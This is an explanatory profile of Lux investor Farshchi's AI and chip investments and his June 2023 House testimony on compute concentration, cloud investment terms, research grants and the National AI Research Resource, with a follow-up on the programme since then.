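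Mythic tried a more radical approach for running already trained networks. It stores each weight as an electrical property of a flash memory cell. A voltage applied to the cell produces a current proportional to the voltage times the weight, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The memory does the arithmetic, so the weights never have to move. But analogue currents are noisy, and the chip must convert the results back into digital numbers.

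Lux joined Mythic's 2017 funding round, but Farshchi's Lux page does not mention the company, so his role in the investment is uncertain. Mythic ran out of cash in 2022, restarted with new funding in 2023, and raised $125 million in late 2025.

Covariant applied neural networks to robot arms in warehouses. Its software used camera images and records of earlier attempts to learn how to grasp objects it had never seen, whereas older robots needed programmed instructions for each item. Farshchi funded Covariant, according to the notes to a podcast interview on Podbean. In August 2024 Amazon hired Covariant's three best-known founders and about a quarter of its staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to its AI models. Amazon did not buy the company, which remained separate. Neither side announced a price, so Lux's return on Covariant is also unknown.

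Farshchi also led Lux's investment in MosaicML, which helped businesses train their own AI models, including large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Training one can take hundreds of processors several weeks. MosaicML's software divided the work among the processors, restarted it after hardware failures and used methods that reached the same quality with less computing. Customers could keep their data and the finished model private.

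Databricks, a data software company, announced on 26 June 2023 that it would buy MosaicML for about $1.3 billion, including payments to keep staff, four days after Farshchi had praised MosaicML to Congress. Amazon had paid the same price for Zoox, but Zoox had raised roughly $1 billion, including loans, while MosaicML had raised about $64 million. Even allowing for the shares that founders and employees owned, MosaicML was almost certainly a much better deal for its investors as a group. Farshchi's 2026 profile at Lux nevertheless includes Zoox and omits MosaicML.

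He returned to hardware with his two most recent AI investments. Cognichip, which announced $33 million in seed funding in May 2025 with Lux as a lead investor, is training AI models to help design chips. Engineers usually spend years turning a specification into circuits, arranging them on silicon and checking that they work, and Cognichip hopes to halve that time.

Majestic Labs announced $100 million in funding in November 2025, including a seed round that Lux led. It is building servers with far more memory than usual, so that a large model can fit in one machine instead of being spread over many with partly idle processors. The main evidence of Farshchi's own role in both companies is the Draftboard profile that lists his board seats. Neither company has yet shown that its product works for customers as the founders promise.

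Farshchi's engineering background fits the chip companies well. Mythic's problem of turning faint analogue signals into reliable digital numbers resembles the one he faced with his brain recorder, though there is no evidence that his doctorate led Lux to invest. The evidence of a personal connection is stronger for MosaicML, whose co-founder and chief executive, Naveen Rao, had previously run Nervana. This fits Farshchi's habit of finding companies through chief executives he has already funded.

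## What he told Congress about artificial intelligence

Farshchi testified on 22 June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a rush of investment in AI. The hearing was about how the federal government could advance AI "in a trustworthy and beneficial manner for all Americans", according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2023).

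Farshchi was one of five witnesses. Jason Matheny ran RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Clement Delangue was chief executive of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard, had been in charge of algorithmic accountability at Twitter. Dewey Murdick directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Farshchi was the only investor, and his firm owned part of Hugging Face.

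He asked Congress for wider access to the computing power needed to train and run AI models, and for larger grants for the best researchers.

### Who controls the compute

In his *Written Testimony Before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2023), Farshchi began his argument with the cost of training the largest language models, which he put at more than $100 million each for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, without giving a source. The computing power came from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so much of the money invested in AI start-ups ended up with those three. They also trained their own models, so start-ups were often paying their competitors. He compared this concentration to Standard Oil, which dominated the American oil industry in the late 19th century.

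The comparison is a little unfair, since Standard Oil was one company and the three cloud suppliers compete with each other. Farshchi's own example also weakens his point about cost. He told the committee that MosaicML's models had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, though the company had raised less than $100 million. GPT-3 was three years old by then, and OpenAI had already released GPT-4. A small company could evidently build a useful model without spending $100 million, but it could not afford to build one that competed with the newest.

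Farshchi pressed hardest for Congress to authorise and fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a planned programme to give researchers access to compute, data and AI tools. A 2020 law had set up a task force to design it, which delivered its plan in January 2023. He also wanted federal incentives for companies trying to compete with the three big suppliers, and suggested that start-ups might receive compute directly.

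Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether this was possible. She said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently suggested that nobody might be able to catch up in computing power. Farshchi thought the country could. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's transcript, he argued that the three companies had built their computers for internal use and only later used them to train AI. He said that chips designed for many uses perform less well at any one task, so a machine built only to train language models could catch up quickly. He compared the effort to building equipment for the Second World War.

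The engineering principle is right, but the big suppliers were already applying it. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had designed specifically to train OpenAI's models, and said it was among the five most powerful publicly known. A government project would have competed with purpose-built machines from the start.

Farshchi also wanted the government to release more of its data. When Valerie Foushee, a congresswoman from North Carolina, asked what smaller companies needed, he replied that they did not know whether training on certain data sets was illegal or unethical, and that an official source would remove the doubt. The doubt would remain for other data, however, and large language models learn from a great deal of the internet, which government records could not replace. Other members spent much of the hearing asking whether copying books and songs to train models was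 legal.

### How strict the cloud deals were

Farshchi's most specific accusation was that Google and Microsoft were investing in AI start-ups on condition that the money was "spent solely on their own compute resources". He said this aloud, but in his written testimony he said only that the billions raised by AI companies were flowing back to the firms that already held the most data.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, later demanded internal documents about three of the largest deals. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that developers had to spend "a large portion" of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The report also compiles the publicly reported amounts.

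| Partnership | Investment | Cloud spending promised in return |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any promise attached to the second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

"Solely" was probably too strong, because a start-up also has to pay its staff. But Farshchi was close to the truth about his example, OpenAI, which had used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud supplier since 2019. Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested, though it could also buy from Amazon. The practice grew much larger after the hearing, when much of the money in the table arrived.

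These terms make an investment cheaper for a cloud company than for anyone else. Suppose a supplier invests $1 billion and the start-up spends $800 million of it on the supplier's cloud. If providing that service costs $500 million, the supplier earns back $300 million and has in effect paid $700 million for its shares. Unlike a venture capital firm, a supplier also has some protection if the start-up fails. One supplier noted that it could then resell the computers' capacity or use it internally.

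The FTC staff also found terms that support his warning about entrenchment better than the spending promises do. Suppliers could see their partners' finances and some of the partners' core technology. One supplier planned to train its own models on its partner's output. In at least one deal, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before the model appeared on the supplier's cloud.

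Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that such partnerships could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they needed to build AI. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the report but told readers to skip its section on possible effects or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. They argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry. The objection is fair, but it does not affect the findings about the contracts. The staff did not judge whether any of the companies had broken the law.

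### Larger grants for fewer researchers

Farshchi's second proposal was for the government to concentrate more of its research money on the strongest researchers. He said the Department of Defense already did this, while the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university science, tended to spread its grants more widely. He thought both approaches had value but that Congress should shift the balance toward the first.

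He gave two examples from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military. One was John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who invented TRPO and PPO, two methods for training programs by trial and error. Both limit how far a single update can change the program's behaviour, so one misleading result does not undo what the program has learned. OpenAI used PPO in training ChatGPT.

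The other was Jonathan Ho, whose work on diffusion models led to many of today's image generators. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that has been added to pictures. It can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture appears.

The papers' acknowledgements support Farshchi's claim about Schulman but not about Ho. The 2015 TRPO paper thanks DARPA for a young faculty award, along with the Navy and Army research offices. Schulman published PPO in 2017, when he was already at OpenAI. The 2020 diffusion paper credits the Office of Naval Research and an NSF fellowship, but not DARPA, and thanks Google for the use of its processors. The Defense Department helped fund both men's work, so Farshchi's broader claim holds. However, Ho's fellowship came from the NSF, whose approach Farshchi was contrasting with DARPA's, and the processors came from Google,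 one of the companies he was worried about.

Two successes are also weak evidence that concentrated funding works better in general. A fair test would include the large grants that led nowhere. Farshchi would know the importance of counting failures, since he invests expecting most of his companies to fail.

He admitted that the proposal conflicted with his first one. He wrote that OpenAI had taken the lead in language models by concentrating its resources while rivals experimented with many technologies. He said this concentration was "in tension with the need for democratizing the tools and resources" of AI research, and that Congress should both widen access and fund work at the frontier.

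That is harder to agree with when money is limited. By his figure, $100 million would pay for one leading model. The same amount divided among 900 research teams would give each about $111,000. He did not suggest how to split a fixed budget between the two, which is the decision Congress would have to make.

### Safety and secrecy

Farshchi said much less about safety than about competition. In his written testimony, he mentioned safety mainly as a commercial problem, when describing Fiddler AI, a Lux company that monitors and audits AI applications. He wrote that alignment and safety issues were "becoming critical for productizing AI". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. He said Fiddler's product helped businesses avoid harming themselves through biased results, models that grew less accurate over time and "algorithms going rogue".

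Farshchi worried that the leading companies would hide how their systems worked to keep their advantage, and he told Congress to question any company that used competition or safety to justify secrecy. His suspicion was reasonable, since a company that wants to protect a trade secret has an incentive to call it a safety measure.

Matheny, by contrast, told the committee that people might use the largest models to develop cyber weapons or biological weapons, or to spread disinformation on a huge scale. He wanted companies to assess the risks before training very large models and to test the models before release, including by red teaming, in which experts try to make a system fail or cause harm. He thought these steps were especially important before developers made a large model freely downloadable, because they cannot take it back afterwards.

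The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can be open without giving everyone a copy of its model. It can publish its test results and let outsiders examine the model. Chowdhury proposed something close to this, with access for independent researchers and legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith. Farshchi did not say which kind of openness he meant.

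Chowdhury also rejected the idea that rules hold back innovation. "Brakes help you drive faster," she said. In her experience, large companies that decided against using an AI system nearly always did so because they could not predict what it would do or whether it might break the law. Clear standards, she said, would show them where they could safely experiment. Farshchi wanted an audit for driverless cars but proposed no comparable test for language models.

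Farshchi's and Matheny's proposals are harder to reconcile on compute. Matheny wanted to use cloud suppliers as checkpoints. Companies would have to report very large training runs, such as those using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and suppliers with federal contracts would have to make their customers test models for safety. These rules are easier to enforce when there are few suppliers, but Farshchi's plan would create more suppliers and more companies able to train large models. The government could partly satisfy both men by attaching safety conditions to any compute it subsidised, but neither of them raised this option.

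Farshchi also presented his proposals as a way to stay ahead of China, noting that researchers there published more papers on AI and filed more patents. Murdick, who had studied Chinese technology for more than 15 years, pointed out that China had more than four times as many people as the United States, so raw counts of papers and patents would favour it. He also said that fear of China should not deter the government from overseeing AI.

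### What Lux stood to gain

Farshchi told the committee that the AI companies he praised were in Lux's portfolio. In his spoken testimony, he praised Hugging Face, MosaicML and Runway, which makes video from text and images. The committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, mentioned that Lux had led Hugging Face's latest funding round. Farshchi did not spell out that his proposals could make these companies more valuable. MosaicML's customers needed a great deal of compute, and cheaper compute would let more of them train models. If more researchers had access to compute, Hugging Face would also have more models to host.

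Lux had less to gain through MosaicML than it might appear, because the sale to Databricks was probably almost settled when Farshchi spoke and a new federal programme would have taken years to affect MosaicML's sales. Lux had a more lasting interest in the wider market for AI investment, where cloud companies were competing with venture capital firms and could offer start-ups compute as well as money. If start-ups could get compute elsewhere, they would have less reason to take money from Microsoft or Google, and they would take longer to spend an investment from a firm like Lux.

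His answers on other subjects were also related to the firm's business. When Lucas asked about defence, Farshchi predicted that private investors would put more money into companies that sell to the government, and named Palantir and SpaceX as examples. In his written testimony, he had praised Anduril, a weapons maker in which Lux owned shares. Lux later backed Majestic Labs, whose servers are meant for large models like those he had discussed with Lofgren.

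None of this makes the case for NAIRR wrong, and people with no stake in Lux had made it before him. Congress created the task force in 2020, when few people had heard of large language models, and the NSF and the White House science office led it. Lofgren said in her opening statement that a major barrier to training AI specialists was poor access to computing and data outside large companies and the richest institutions. The National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body, also supports NAIRR and wider access to government data, but its members have much the same interests as Lux.

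The independent support was mostly for giving researchers access, and was less clear for subsidising rival cloud suppliers or giving compute to start-ups. Lux had most to gain from those last two proposals, and Farshchi offered the least evidence for them.

### NAIRR since the hearing

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024, seven months after Farshchi asked Congress to fund it. The NSF leads it, and government agencies, companies and non-profits contribute computing time, data and software. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but is now becoming a permanent part of the NSF's work.

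In September 2026 the NSF announced an operations centre to run the permanent programme, with a single website where researchers can find computing, data and models. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the operations centre with a partner in Texas. In the San Diego centre's announcement, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, Bruch (2026) reported that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, and that the operations centre would receive $35 million over five years.

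That is $7 million a year, or about 7% of what Farshchi said it cost to train one leading model. GrantExec's grant listing, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, says the money is for running and coordinating the programme and cannot pay for research or new computers. The computing power has to come from elsewhere, so researchers receive more than the grant figure suggests. Even so, the task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years.

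The pilot has given many researchers access to tools they might not otherwise have had, which was the part of Farshchi's case with the broadest support. It has done less to reduce the dominance of the big suppliers. Its partners include Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, so researchers seeking an alternative to the dominant companies may end up using services those companies donated. Some smaller suppliers have also joined, including Voltage Park, which rents out computers for AI and will offer computing time, according to the NSF.

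Farshchi has said little in public about AI policy since the hearing. His later interviews are mainly about robots, start-ups and how he chooses investments.
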